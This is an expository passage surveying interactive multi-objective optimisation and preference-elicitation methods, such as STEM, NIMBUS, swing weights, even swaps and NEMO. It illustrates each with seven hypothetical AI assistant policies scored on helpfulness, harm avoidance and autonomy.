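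### STEM and NIMBUS: saying what may get worse

When a decision maker sets a target, she states what she wants but not what she would give up for it. In some methods, she instead sees a solution and states which concessions she would make. The earliest well-known example is STEM (the "step method"), from 1971. According to *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), the decision maker sees a compromise solution and relaxes one or more of its criteria, and each concession narrows the set of remaining solutions.

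In a simplified run with the seven policies, the program starts with P5, the policy whose largest scaled gap from the ideal point is smallest. The decision maker finds P5's autonomy score of 76 more than satisfactory and agrees to give up as much as 16 points of it. The program then requires at least 60 on autonomy and at least P5's own scores of 70 on helpfulness and 60 on harm avoidance. Only P2 and P5 qualify. The program shows her P2 next because it is closer to the ideal on the two criteria she wants to improve.

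If she had offered only 10 points, the program would have shown her P5 again. P6 meets the new autonomy limit of 66, but its helpfulness is 2 points lower than P5's, and she never said that helpfulness could fall. She would have no way of knowing that giving up those 2 points would make P6 available. Getting the same solution back after a concession is a sign that the limits are too tight, so the analyst should ask about the other criteria before concluding that nothing better exists. The limits also accumulate from round to round, so an early answer can rule out policies that she would have liked later.

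NIMBUS, which Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä developed, asks about every criterion at once. The decision maker looks at the current solution and puts each criterion into one of five classes:

1. improve it as much as possible;
2. improve it up to a level that she names;
3. keep it as it is;
4. let it get worse, down to a limit that she names;
5. let it change freely.

According to *Classification in NIMBUS*, in the documentation for DESDEO, an open-source package of interactive methods, at least one criterion must be in the first two classes and at least one in the last two. A decision maker who wants every criterion to improve therefore learns before the search begins that this isn't possible.

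Suppose she is looking at P5 and wants more harm avoidance. She will let helpfulness and autonomy fall, but not below 65. Apart from P5 itself, only P6 meets these limits, and it raises harm avoidance from 60 to 66. The program therefore returns P6 if it treats her limits as strict.

According to its website, NIMBUS can turn one classification into up to four optimization problems, which may have different solutions. One of them uses the achievement function. Its target here would be (65, 85, 65), which combines her two limits with the best available harm avoidance, and P2 would win at −0.333. But P2's autonomy is 60, below the limit she gave. Showing her both policies is useful because her choice indicates how firmly she meant the autonomy limit of 65.

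### NAUTILUS: starting from a poor point

STEM and NIMBUS begin with a Pareto optimal solution, so improving one criterion always makes at least one other worse, which may be one reason sessions are so short. NAUTILUS avoids this by starting from a point that is poor on every criterion, usually the nadir point. It then moves towards the front in steps that improve all the criteria together. The decision maker guides the direction, for instance by saying how much of the improvement should go to each criterion. In the example, she starts at (55, 40, 50). If she moves towards P2 in four equal steps, she passes through (60, 47.5, 52.5), (65, 55, 55) and (70, 62.5, 57.5) and arrives at (75, 70, 60).

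The trade-offs remain, but they appear as options she can no longer reach. From the nadir point she can reach any of P1 to P6 without getting worse on any criterion. After the first step, P1, P3 and P4 are out of reach, because each is worse than her current position on some criterion. After the second step she can still reach P2, P5 or P6, but after the third only P2 is left. A good display therefore shows the best score still attainable on each criterion. Without it, she may feel that she is only gaining while she gives up the policies with the most autonomy.

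The intermediate points also don't correspond to actual policies. No assistant in the table scores (65, 55, 55), so the company has no replies to show her, and she has to judge the point from the numbers alone. This is a drawback if she would notice a missing criterion by reading replies. An experiment with 164 students gives some evidence on whether the gentler path leads to better decisions.

### Reference points in evolutionary search

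The seven policies are already on a list, but when the program has to search for solutions, a reference point can also guide the search. R-NSGA-II does this with a small change to NSGA-II. It still sorts solutions by dominance but replaces crowding distance with closeness to the reference point. To measure the distance, it divides the gap between score and target on each criterion by that criterion's range, squares the result and multiplies it by a weight, then adds up these terms and takes the square root. It also thins out clustered solutions so that the population doesn't collapse onto one point.

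NSGA-II dropped P6 when it had five places to fill. R-NSGA-II, given a target of 70 on every criterion and equal weights, ranks P6 first, at a distance of 0.09 from the target, and drops P1, which is 0.56 away.

R-NSGA-II inherits goal programming's fault of counting the amount by which a solution exceeds a target as distance from it. With the modest target of (65, 55, 50), it ranks P3 ahead of P5, even though P3 misses the helpfulness target and P5 beats all three targets. P5 ranks lower because the formula penalizes it for exceeding the autonomy target by 26 points.

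A different rule, g-dominance, can cause worse errors because it prefers solutions that meet all the targets or none of them to solutions that meet only some. *An Ontology of Preference-Based Multi-objective Metaheuristics* (Li, Yevseyeva and colleagues, 2016) points out that the rule can therefore prefer a dominated solution to the one that dominates it. For example, with a target of 70 on every criterion, policy P7 meets no target and P2 meets two, so g-dominance prefers P7, although P2 is better on every criterion.

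Interactive WASF-GA, which Ruiz, Luque and colleagues (2015) introduced in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Method*, builds the achievement function into the search.

1. The decision maker gives a reference point and says how many solutions she wants to compare.
2. The program creates that many sets of weights, each of which gives a different version of the achievement function for the same target.
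3. In each generation, the first front consists of the solutions that do best on each version, the second front of the next best, and so on. The earliest fronts survive.
4. She sees the final first front and picks her favourite. She can then stop, move the target or ask for more solutions near the same one.

The next round can start from the final population, which saves time. The weights in step 2 spread the results over the part of the front that the target defines, and don't represent her values. If the target is attainable, that part consists of the solutions that meet every level. If it isn't, it consists of the Pareto optimal solutions that exceed no level, since Ruiz and colleagues assume that she won't want to exceed one level at the expense of another. For the target (70, 72, 76), both P5 and P6 fit this description. If the analyst shows her both, the scales no longer determine which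 one she sees.

### When a target helps the search and when it misleads

*Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether giving an algorithm a reference point improves its search. The study compared six evolutionary algorithms that use a reference point with three that don't, running each algorithm 31 times on standard test problems with two to ten criteria. Some reference points were near the middle of the front and others near an edge, and they lay on the front, beyond it or short of it.

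With two criteria, the target often made little difference. Two of the three algorithms without a target easily covered the whole front, including the part near the target. The better algorithms that used a target still got closer to the single best-fitting solution. Their advantage grew with the number of criteria, because a population of fixed size is spread thinly over a large front and may have few members near the target.

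How an algorithm used the target mattered as much as whether it had one. R-NSGA-II did well. So did PBEA, which uses an achievement function, and MOEA/D-NUMS, which shifts its search directions towards the target. In most cases, the g-dominance algorithm and one other did worse than the algorithms that had no target.

Badly placed targets caused trouble even for good algorithms. In one test with three criteria, Li and colleagues set a target that was better than the ideal point on every criterion, as a real person might do by asking for the best of everything. Only MOEA/D-NUMS gave sensible results. The solutions from PBEA and the g-dominance algorithm spread over the front almost as if there were no target, and those from the other three algorithms, including R-NSGA-II, ended up on an edge of the front for no good reason. The edge result is worse for the decision maker because she could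 mistake a tight cluster for an answer to her request, whereas she can see from a wide spread that her target had no effect.

To test whether moving the target fixes this, they used share data for 58 companies on the Shenzhen stock exchange. The program looked for portfolios with a high expected return, low variance and positive skewness, meaning that large gains are more likely than large losses. The first target was very ambitious on all three criteria, and the algorithms with a target found much the same portfolios as those without. With a more realistic second target, R-NSGA-II and PBEA got much closer. Some of their portfolios beat the target, so the third target was slightly more ambitious, and they found good solutions around that too. MOEA/D-NUMS, which had performed best in the earlier tests, did badly here, probably because the three criteria had very different scales.

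This is good evidence that an algorithm can follow a moving target and recover from a greedy start, but weaker evidence about people. The researchers chose all three targets themselves, knowing how such problems behave. They acknowledge that their measure of quality also depends on the current target, so it rises partly because the target has become more reasonable. All of their experiments define the best solution as the one that fits the target best, so they don't show whether a person would prefer that solution.

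Ceyhan's experiments come closer to that question, though with a language model in the decision maker's place. The model could look up the value of any solution it had seen, but it was not given the formula behind the values. It searched for the best solution with the reference point method and with NIMBUS, in 30 runs for each type of problem. On problems with three criteria and about 4,900 Pareto optimal solutions, it examined about 18 solutions per run with either method. When the hidden formula was a weighted sum, the reference point method found the best solution in 7 runs and NIMBUS in none. On average, the reference point method fell short of the best value by 1.6 percent of the range of values on the front, and NIMBUS by 6.4 percent. With two criteria NIMBUS did better, finding the best solution in 22 runs, compared with 7 for the reference point method. So when preferences are fixed,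 a short series of targets or classifications can get close to the best solution in a large set. A person whose preferences change during the session, or who gets tired, might do less well.

### Targets, thresholds and weights

A decision maker who says "70 for harm avoidance" could mean several things, and a program that learns values from her answer has to interpret it as she meant it.

She may mean a minimum threshold, so that anything below 70 is unacceptable however good it is otherwise. Thresholds can express the view that no amount of helpfulness makes up for serious harm, which neither a target nor a weight can do. Some methods for steering language models use them. But thresholds don't rank the policies that pass, and a small change in them can greatly change which policies do. Thresholds of 60 on all three criteria leave P2, P5 and P6, and thresholds of 65 leave only P6. Thresholds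 of 70 leave nothing, although a target of 70 would still have returned P6.

A weight implies much more about a decision maker's preferences than a target level does. If harm avoidance has twice the weight of helpfulness, then one point of harm avoidance is worth two points of helpfulness, whatever the current level of each. A learner that knows all the weights can predict her choice between any two policies, including policies that don't exist yet. But if the weights are wrong, or if her trade-offs vary with the level, it can mispredict her choices at any level.

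A target commits her to less than the other kinds of answer do. It tells the learner which region she wants to see next, and it may be a settled wish, a guess or an experiment. The learner shouldn't treat the achievement function as a model of her values and use it to rank all the policies. For the target (70, 70, 70), the function ranks P7 above P1, but nothing she said implies that she would prefer P7. Wierzbicki says explicitly that the program should take her instructions as given and not try to work out her utility function. He compares the program to staff working for a boss, and the achievement function describes the staff, not the boss. The learner also can't infer her target from her final choice, since targets of 70 on everything and of 80 on everything both lead to P6.

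A learner can use what the decision maker does after seeing the results. When she moves the target from (70, 70, 70) to (70, 60, 80) and then accepts P5, she has chosen P5 over P6 after seeing both, which is as informative as any pairwise comparison. The move also gives a reason for her choice, because she lowered one target to raise another. If she then says that she would never go below 60 on harm avoidance, the learner also has a threshold. It is best to record the three kinds of statement separately and, for any number she gives, to ask what she would do if she couldn't have it.

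Programs can also confuse targets, weights and priorities. ParetoChat, Ceyhan's system, uses a language model to translate ordinary requests into these forms. In a test on assigning couriers to orders, a user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay. Each time the system only gave delay a large weight, and it didn't put delay first until the user named the method. It showed the weights it had used, so the user could see the misunderstanding.

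Targets also need meaningful scales. A person can want "at most 2 percent of harmless requests refused", and an engineer can check whether a model meets it. Neither is possible with "70 for autonomy" if the score comes from a reward model with an arbitrary zero point. Before asking for targets on such a criterion, the company should show the decision maker replies that score 50, 70 and 90, so that she knows what each level means in practice.

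## Asking how much of one thing is worth another

To learn what the decision maker would give up to reach a target, the analyst has to ask for a trade-off rate. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes this rate as how much improvement on one objective is needed to make up for a loss on another.

Suppose the decision maker is looking at P6, which scores 68 on helpfulness and 66 on both harm avoidance and autonomy. The analyst asks how much helpfulness she would give up for 10 more points of harm avoidance, and she says 5. For 10 more points of autonomy she would give up 8. A point of harm avoidance is therefore worth half a point of helpfulness to her, and a point of autonomy is worth 0.8. Used as weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, her answers give these totals:

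| P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154.0 | 158.0 | 142.5 | 155.5 | **160.8** | 153.8 | 132.5 |

P5 ranks first, and P6, where she gave her answers, ranks fifth. This doesn't mean she dislikes P6, because no linear weights rank it first and any answers would have led her to another option. Oddly, P1, with a harm avoidance of 40, scores slightly higher than P6. She gave her rate with a gain of 10 points in mind, but the sum applies it to a loss of 26. Much of the difference between the methods below is in how far they rely on a rate away from the point where she stated it.

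### Using rates as a direction

In *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg (1972) relied on a trade-off rate only near the point where the decision maker gave it. They assumed that she has a value function that she can't write down but can apply to particular cases. If at P6 she would give up at most 5 points of helpfulness for 10 of harm avoidance, then near P6 a point of harm avoidance adds half as much value as a point of helpfulness. Her rates therefore show the direction in which value rises fastest, but not how fast it rises. Miettinen (1994) sets out the steps of the method in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*.

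1. The decision maker picks a reference criterion, here helpfulness, and the program picks a starting solution.
2. She states her rate between the reference criterion and each of the others at that solution.
3. The program treats those rates, and the slopes of the criteria themselves, as if they stayed the same everywhere, and finds the solution that would then be best.
4. It shows her several solutions on the way from the current one to that one, and she picks her favourite.
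5. She states new rates there. The cycle repeats until the program proposes the solution she already has, or until she wants to stop.

The method needs solutions between the policies, so suppose the company may choose among policies at random and she cares about average scores. The program moves from P6 toward P5. Halfway there, the scores are (69, 63, 71). If she doesn't want harm avoidance to drop further, she stops there and answers the questions again, perhaps asking for much more autonomy in return for each point of harm avoidance she gives up.

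Step 4 partly protects her from her own bad answers, because she can refuse to move, but it doesn't show her that a better direction existed. The solutions she sees may also be worse than necessary. For example, a mixture of 30 percent P2 and 70 percent P5 averages (71.5, 63, 71.2), which is at least as good as the halfway point on every criterion. The program can replace each solution with a Pareto optimal one before showing it, but this takes more computing.

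Getting the rates is the harder problem. Miettinen repeats the example of a politician who must say what rise in unemployment would exactly make up for a 1 percent fall in inflation. A rate at a point is exact only for tiny changes, but nobody can tell whether a tenth of a point of autonomy is worth 0.08 points of helpfulness. If the analyst makes the change large enough to notice, the answer is an average of rates that may vary across that change. According to one analysis that Miettinen cites, inconsistent answers only slow the method down, under certain assumptions. But in another example, a session ended at the wrong solution because the decision maker couldn't perceive small differences. Some later versions accept a range, such as "between 6 and 9 points", which seems a more honest answer.

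The program can also supply the rate. In the interactive surrogate worth trade-off method, it computes the trade available on the front at the current solution, for example one point of autonomy for 0.6 points of helpfulness, and the decision maker scores how much she likes that trade from −10 to 10. (A later version allows only five answers.) If she scores every trade 0, her own rates match those on the front, and no small move along it would help her.

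### Accepting and refusing trades

In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, Zionts and Wallenius (1976) asked the decision maker whether she liked particular trades, but never asked her for numbers. Their program tracks all the weights that fit her answers so far.

1. The program chooses some weights and finds the policy that they rank first.
2. She compares that policy with each of its neighbours, meaning the policies that can tie with it for first place under some weights.
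3. Each answer removes the weights that would have ranked the two policies the other way round.
4. The program chooses new weights from those that remain. The process ends when she prefers no neighbour.

With starting weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the program finds P2, whose neighbours are P1, P3, P4 and P5. If the decision maker's preferences follow the rates she gave earlier, she prefers P5 to P2, and P2 to the other three. By preferring P5 she accepts a loss of 5 points of helpfulness and 10 of harm avoidance for a gain of 16 points of autonomy. Writing h, s and a for the weights on helpfulness, harm avoidance and autonomy, this means that

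16a > 5h + 10s.

The starting weights fail this test, since 1.6 is less than 6.5. Weights of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 fit all four answers and rank P5 first. She has already placed all of P5's neighbours (P1, P2 and P4) below it, so the program can stop without finding her rates of 0.5 and 0.8.

If two policies are too similar to compare, the program describes the trade between them and asks whether she would like to move in that direction. Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004) point out in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm* that her answer leads to the same kind of inequality.

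P6 never appears in such a session, because the program shows only policies that some weights rank first. A decision maker who judges an assistant by its weakest side would end up with P2 or P5 and never learn that she would have preferred P6. The analyst can check for this by showing her P6 anyway. If she prefers it to both P2 and P5, no weights fit her answers.

In longer sessions such conflicts arise on their own. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* explains that the inequalities are only a linear approximation, so a person whose real preferences are curved will eventually contradict them. The standard remedy is to delete her oldest answers until some weights fit the rest. This is sensible if those answers were mistakes, but if her trade-off rates really do change from one solution to another, the program is deleting true answers, and the analyst should at least count how many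 it has deleted.

### Indifference questions and swing weights

Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 procedure covers the whole range of each criterion instead of the area around one solution. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) describe it in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The analyst first checks whether points are worth the same at every level. For example, the analyst asks the decision maker what harm avoidance score would make the rise from 40 to that score worth the same sacrifice as the rise from there to 85. If she says 62.5, which is halfway, a straight line will probably do. If she says 55, points near the bottom are worth more to her, and the analyst draws a curve.

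The weights come from comparing imaginary policies, scored in the order helpfulness, harm avoidance, autonomy. One policy has the best harm avoidance and the worst of everything else, (55, 85, 50). Another has the worst harm avoidance and autonomy, and the decision maker adjusts its helpfulness until she finds the two policies equally good. If her trade-off rates are the same everywhere, she stops at (77.5, 40, 50). The full range of harm avoidance is then worth 22.5 points of helpfulness, or 0.64 of helpfulness's full range of 35. When she does the same for autonomy, she stops at a helpfulness of 83, so the full range of autonomy is worth 28 points of helpfulness, or 0.8 of its range.

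Swing weighting reaches the same numbers with easier questions. The decision maker imagines a policy at the nadir point, (55, 40, 50), and says which criterion she would most like to swing from worst to best. She picks helpfulness, which gets a score of 100. She then scores the other two swings relative to it, with about 64 for harm avoidance and 80 for autonomy. Dividing each score by the range of its criterion (35, 45 and 35) gives the value of one point on that criterion, again in the proportions 1, 0.5 and 0.8.

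A swing score measures the value of a whole range, so it has to change when the range does, and people easily get this wrong. Dropping P1, for example, shrinks the ranges of helpfulness and harm avoidance to 20 and 25. If her values haven't changed, the decision maker should now give autonomy 100, helpfulness 71 and harm avoidance 45. But she may think of helpfulness as "the most important one" and repeat her old scores. The weights are then 1, 0.51 and 0.46, and P2 beats P5 by 138.4 to 135.6, so dropping P1 has changed the winner, as it did with the achievement function.

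Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their judgments too little when the range changes. This happened with both methods they tested, though less with a regression procedure than when people stated the ratios directly. Asking "How important is harm avoidance to you?" is likely to be worse, because the question mentions no range. An analyst can check for this error by turning the scores back into a trade, such as "So you would give up 5 points of helpfulness to gain 10 points of harm avoidance?", and seeing whether it surprises the respondent, which would mean the weights are wrong.

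### Even swaps

Keeney and Raiffa later developed a method with John Hammond, called even swaps, that uses no weights. In each swap, the decision maker changes an option's score on one criterion and adjusts its score on another so that she likes the altered option exactly as much as the original. She repeats this until one option plainly beats the other.

To compare P2 with P5, she first lowers P2's harm avoidance from 70 to 60 to match P5's. At her usual rate, those 10 points are worth 5 points of helpfulness, so she adds 5, and P2 becomes (80, 60, 60). She can now ignore harm avoidance. She then raises P2's autonomy from 60 to 76 to match P5's and subtracts 12.8 points of helpfulness in exchange, which gives (67.2, 60, 76). P5 scores (70, 60, 76), so it wins by 2.8 points of helpfulness, the same margin as in the weighted sum.

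Unlike the sum, this method allows her rates to change along the way. Perhaps each point of harm avoidance below 66 is worth a full point of helpfulness to her, but each point above 66 is worth only half a point. Lowering P2's harm avoidance from 70 to 60 then requires 8 points of helpfulness in compensation instead of 5. After the autonomy swap, P2 is at (70.2, 60, 76) and narrowly beats P5. Using the weights she stated at P6 would have led to the wrong policy for her, and the analyst could not have detected the error from her original two answers.

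Even swaps resolve only the current choice. When training produces an eighth policy, she has to start swapping again, whereas she could rank it immediately with weights. But each swap also records a trade-off rate and the scores at which it applied, and a program can fit a curved value function to a set of these records.

### What happens when people use these methods

The best-known comparison is *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding and colleagues, 1991), in which 200 people weighed the criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. They used direct ratios of importance, swing weights, indifference questions and pricing out, which expresses each change in money. Answers to the indifference questions were the least consistent with each other. The ratio and swing methods were quite internally consistent and agreed fairly well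 with each other. Pricing out gave different weights from the other methods but came closest to the weights of managers at the Department of Energy.

Swing weights aren't necessarily the safest choice. Consistency isn't a good test of a method, because a person can consistently ignore the ranges. Agreement with the managers isn't a good test either, at least for learning people's values, since members of the public may reasonably care about different things from officials. Borcherding and colleagues recommended keeping the indifference questions, asking them carefully and interactively so that people can repair their inconsistencies, and adding pricing out as a cross-check.

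Sun and colleagues found one reason for the inconsistency. They asked 336 people in six European countries about renting an apartment, with rent, commute and distance to the shops as the criteria. In some indifference questions, each person adjusted the criterion most important to them. In others, they adjusted a criterion to match a full swing of the least important one. Perfectly consistent answers would give the same weights for both kinds of question.

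| Criterion, as ranked by each person | Adjusting the most important criterion | Matching the least important criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, in which people start from the worst level of the criterion they are adjusting and don't move far enough from it. In the policy example, a decision maker who stops at a helpfulness of 76 instead of 83 lowers her rate for autonomy from 0.8 to 0.6, which is enough to make P2 win. When Sun and colleagues ranked five invented apartments with both sets of weights, an average of about 1.5 of the 10 pairs came out in the opposite order.

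Their remedy is to ask both ways and fit one set of weights to all the answers. The fitted weights mostly fell between those from each way of asking, as expected when two sets of answers are combined, so this doesn't show that they were closer to what people really wanted. Asking both ways is still worthwhile because a large gap gives the analyst a reason to go back and discuss it. The questions are also hard. About one in six of those who finished gave answers outside the allowed ranges or the same midpoint every time, and Sun and colleagues excluded them.

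Yes-or-no questions are easier, but people don't necessarily like them. Miettinen reports an experiment in which users scored the Zionts-Wallenius method worst of four interactive methods. They found it easy to use but felt they had little control. Sun and colleagues describe another study in which the starting solution affected where the method's users ended up, but not where people ended up when they explored the solutions freely. In the example, an analyst could test for this effect by running the session once from P2 and once from P4.

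### Why comparing replies is not enough

Trade-off rates matter for language models even if nobody has divided quality into criteria, because a model answers many prompts and training can improve some answers and make others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot always identify the model a person prefers.

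The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model B writes the better wedding toast. Two people agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the dose and would rather have model A, while the other cares more about the toast and would rather have model B. Their labels are identical, so any training method that uses only such labels, however many there are, must choose the same model for both people and will be wrong for one of them.

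The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't solve this, because it infers strength of preference from how often people choose each reply, and that frequency measures how obvious a difference is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without a glaring spelling mistake and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, though the medical difference matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, so there is no frequency to observe.

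Whitfill and Slocum conclude that training needs numbers, but their theorem supports a slightly weaker claim, that comparisons within a single prompt fail. If the analyst asks the two people which whole model they would rather have, they give different answers without using numbers. The Zionts-Wallenius questions work this way, because P2 and P5 stand for everything that each policy does. However, Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two chatbots, and asking for a number on each prompt is much quicker.

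Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments from five labelers, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers. For each pair of replies, the labelers stated the most they would happily pay to get the better one, though they didn't actually pay. In some judgments, they instead compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers said this took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models so that the gap between the scores of two replies matched the stated amount, and compared the result with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on plain comparisons without a separate reward model.

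The most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on plain comparisons did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 percent. This is direct evidence that the amounts contain information missing from the comparisons. But with only three prompts, labelers may have added up the amounts they had just written down, which they couldn't do for a real chatbot.

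In a second experiment, a reward model supplied exact amounts in place of people. Training on the amounts reached a 50 percent higher average reward than training on plain comparisons, and did better after 2,000 steps than comparisons did after 14,000. The gains were smaller with the real labels and a small language model. The two methods favoured the better reply about equally often, 51.6 percent of the time with amounts and 51.1 percent with comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. On differences of style, training on amounts did worse, at 55.6 against 66.7 percent, as one would hope if it had shifted effort to more important cases. They report no margins of error for these last figures, and on a small test set different labelers agreed only about 67 percent of the time.

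How quickly people choose and where they look may also reveal how strong their preferences are. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 30 people compare mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their model treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference and a long look at a criterion as a sign of its importance. They report that using these signals brought the model closer to people's actual preferences. When people compare chatbot replies, though, they might choose slowly only because the replies are long.

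### Values that resist exchange

Some people object to all of these questions. They might say that privacy isn't worth any number of points of helpfulness, and that anyone who names a number has misunderstood what a right is. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of people who would be indignant if offered money to spend a month away from their spouse, though they might well take a job that involved as much time away. If he is right, they are refusing to put a price on that time at all, and a higher offer would only insult them more.

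A common reply is that choosing any policy involves this exchange anyway. Choosing P5 over P2 means accepting 10 points less harm avoidance, and if the decision maker won't say what that is worth, an engineer's default weights will determine the choice. This is a good reason to ask her, but it doesn't prove that she has a rate. If she chooses P2, this shows only that P5's extra autonomy wasn't enough. Another 20 points of autonomy might have led her to choose P5, or no amount might have been enough.

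A better reply is to ask what absolute priority would commit the decision maker to. If no amount of anything else makes up for a loss of harm avoidance, she has to choose P3, and after that any policy that scores 86, however useless it is. Most people would refuse at some point. They may really object to trading away a basic level of protection. If a threshold rules out policies below that level, the decision maker can state rates for the rest without saying what would make up for serious harm. Leaving money out of the question may also help, because giving up some helpfulness for more privacy is a familiar choice, while naming a sum for privacy sounds like selling it.

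Some people will still refuse to give a rate, and the program should record the refusal. If it requires a number, they may enter zero or an absurdly large amount, which economists call a protest answer, and the program may treat it as a real rate. Giving the protected criterion a very large weight instead is also unsafe. With a weight of 20 on harm avoidance and 1 on helpfulness, the program will still give up one point of harm avoidance for 21 points of helpfulness, and an optimizer that can train new policies will search for ones that make this trade.

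## Learning from comparisons while an evolutionary search runs

Someone who refuses to say how much privacy is worth may still be able to say which of two policies she prefers. Most interactive evolutionary methods now need only choices like this from the user. The Zionts-Wallenius procedure does too, but it works only on problems where the program can compute the best solution for any weights. An evolutionary algorithm only needs to score each solution it tries, so it can also work on systems that nobody can describe with equations.

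Nearly all of these methods follow the same loop:

1. The algorithm runs for some generations without asking anything, because people find it hard to judge solutions that are still poor on every criterion.
2. The program shows the decision maker a few solutions from the population.
3. She picks the better of two, or ranks several.
4. The program fits a preference model to all her answers so far.
5. The algorithm resumes with a new survival rule that favours solutions the model rates highly. After some generations, the program goes back to step 2.

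In NSGA-II, the model can replace crowding distance, and it then only ranks solutions against others in the same front. It can also change the sorting into fronts, so that a solution she likes can displace one that nothing dominates. Either change could have kept P6, which the standard algorithm dropped because it had close neighbours.

Phelps and Köksalan (2003) describe an early version in *An Interactive Evolutionary Metaheuristic for Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization*. Their program finds the linear weights that best fit the comparisons and scores new solutions by their weighted sum. It also stores rejected solutions so that the decision maker doesn't keep seeing near copies of them. They tested it on packing and network design problems with simulated answers, and found that a few comparisons were enough to reach satisfactory solutions. But the program can only learn preferences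 that linear weights can express.

### Two answers that no weights fit

Suppose the program shows the decision maker P6 next to P2, and then next to P5. She prefers P6 both times because it has no weak side. As before, h, s and a are the weights on helpfulness, harm avoidance and autonomy. P6 has 7 points less helpfulness than P2, 4 points less harm avoidance and 6 points more autonomy, so her first answer means that

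−7h − 4s + 6a > 0.

Compared with P5, P6 has 2 points less helpfulness, 6 points more harm avoidance and 10 points less autonomy, so her second answer means that

−2h + 6s − 10a > 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1.5 gives −10.5h − 6s + 9a > 0. Adding the second gives

−12.5h − a > 0.

This is impossible, because no weight is negative. (The multipliers, 1.5 and 1, are in the same ratio as the 0.6 and 0.4 in the mixture of P2 and P5 that beat P6, and the proof is really the same argument.)

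A program that only knows linear weights has to treat one of her answers as a mistake. Neither is a mistake if points are worth less to her once a score is already good. Suppose each point up to 66 counts in full and each point above 66 counts for a quarter. The totals are then:

| P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 195.25 | 180.75 | 190.75 | 195.5 | **198.5** | 170 |

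The achievement function with a target of 70 on every criterion also fits both answers, since it ranks P6 first. But the two formulas differ on a new policy that scores (90, 90, 60). The sum gives it 204, more than P6, while the achievement function ranks it below P6 because of its low autonomy. Her two answers aren't enough to determine which formula is right, so a method needs a way to handle all the formulas that fit.

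### Fitting a single curved function

*An interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization method based on progressively approximated value functions* (Deb, Sinha and colleagues, 2010) presents PI-EMO-VF, a method that refits one formula after each round of answers. Every few generations, the decision maker ranks a handful of solutions, typically five. The program then fits a polynomial that is the product of as many linear terms as there are criteria.

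In the simplest case, each term is one score minus a constant. With 57 as the constant throughout, the value of a policy is

(helpfulness − 57) × (harm avoidance − 57) × (autonomy − 57).

P6 then gets 11 × 9 × 9 = 891, P5 gets 741 and P2 gets 702. The product penalizes a weak side heavily, because one small factor shrinks the whole result. In the full method, each term can also include some of the other criteria. The program chooses the numbers that maximize the smallest gap in value between solutions she ranked differently. It also requires the function to rise with every criterion at the solutions she ranked.

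The program then uses the fitted function to redefine dominance. It takes the value of her second-ranked solution (741, for P5) as a dividing line. Any solution above the line dominates any solution below it, whatever their scores on the individual criteria. The program still compares two solutions on the same side in the ordinary way. Setting the line at her second choice leaves a margin below her favourite, which is sensible when the function is fitted to so few answers.

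The fitted function also determines when to stop. The program searches from her favourite solution in the direction in which the fitted value rises fastest, using an achievement function with that solution as the reference point. If the search ends very close to where it began, the session ends. If the polynomial has the wrong shape, however, the program may stop at a solution when she would prefer another.

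Deb and colleagues tested PI-EMO-VF on problems with two to five criteria. They used a formula in place of a person to rank solutions, and the method ended close to the solution that scored best under that formula. The amount of ranking is a practical concern. If the decision maker ranks five solutions every five generations, she must provide 20 rankings over a run of 100 generations, each covering ten pairwise comparisons.

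A polynomial can also give badly wrong values for solutions far from those it was fitted to. P1 has a harm avoidance of 40 and an autonomy of 55, which makes two of the polynomial's three factors negative. Their product is positive, so the formula gives P1 a value of 33 × (−17) × (−2) = 1,122, higher than P6's. If she had ranked P1 as well, the program would have needed different constants. A high value for a solution unlike any she has ranked may be wrong, so the program should show her that solution before relying on the value.

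### Keeping every function that fits

Branke, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization driven by robust ordinal regression*, object that picking one of the many functions that fit the comparisons is rather arbitrary. Their method, NEMO, keeps every additive value function that fits. An additive value function has one curve for each criterion and adds up their heights. Each curve can have any shape as long as it never falls when the score rises.

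One solution is *necessarily* at least as good as another if every function that fits the answers scores it at least as high, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one such function does. Before the first answer, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each useful answer adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones.

The program can check infinitely many functions without listing them, because its unknowns are only the heights of the curves at the scores that occur. Each answer is a linear inequality between those heights. To check whether P4 is necessarily at least as good as P3, the program looks for heights that satisfy every answer and still put P3 ahead. Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, either finds such heights or proves that none exist.

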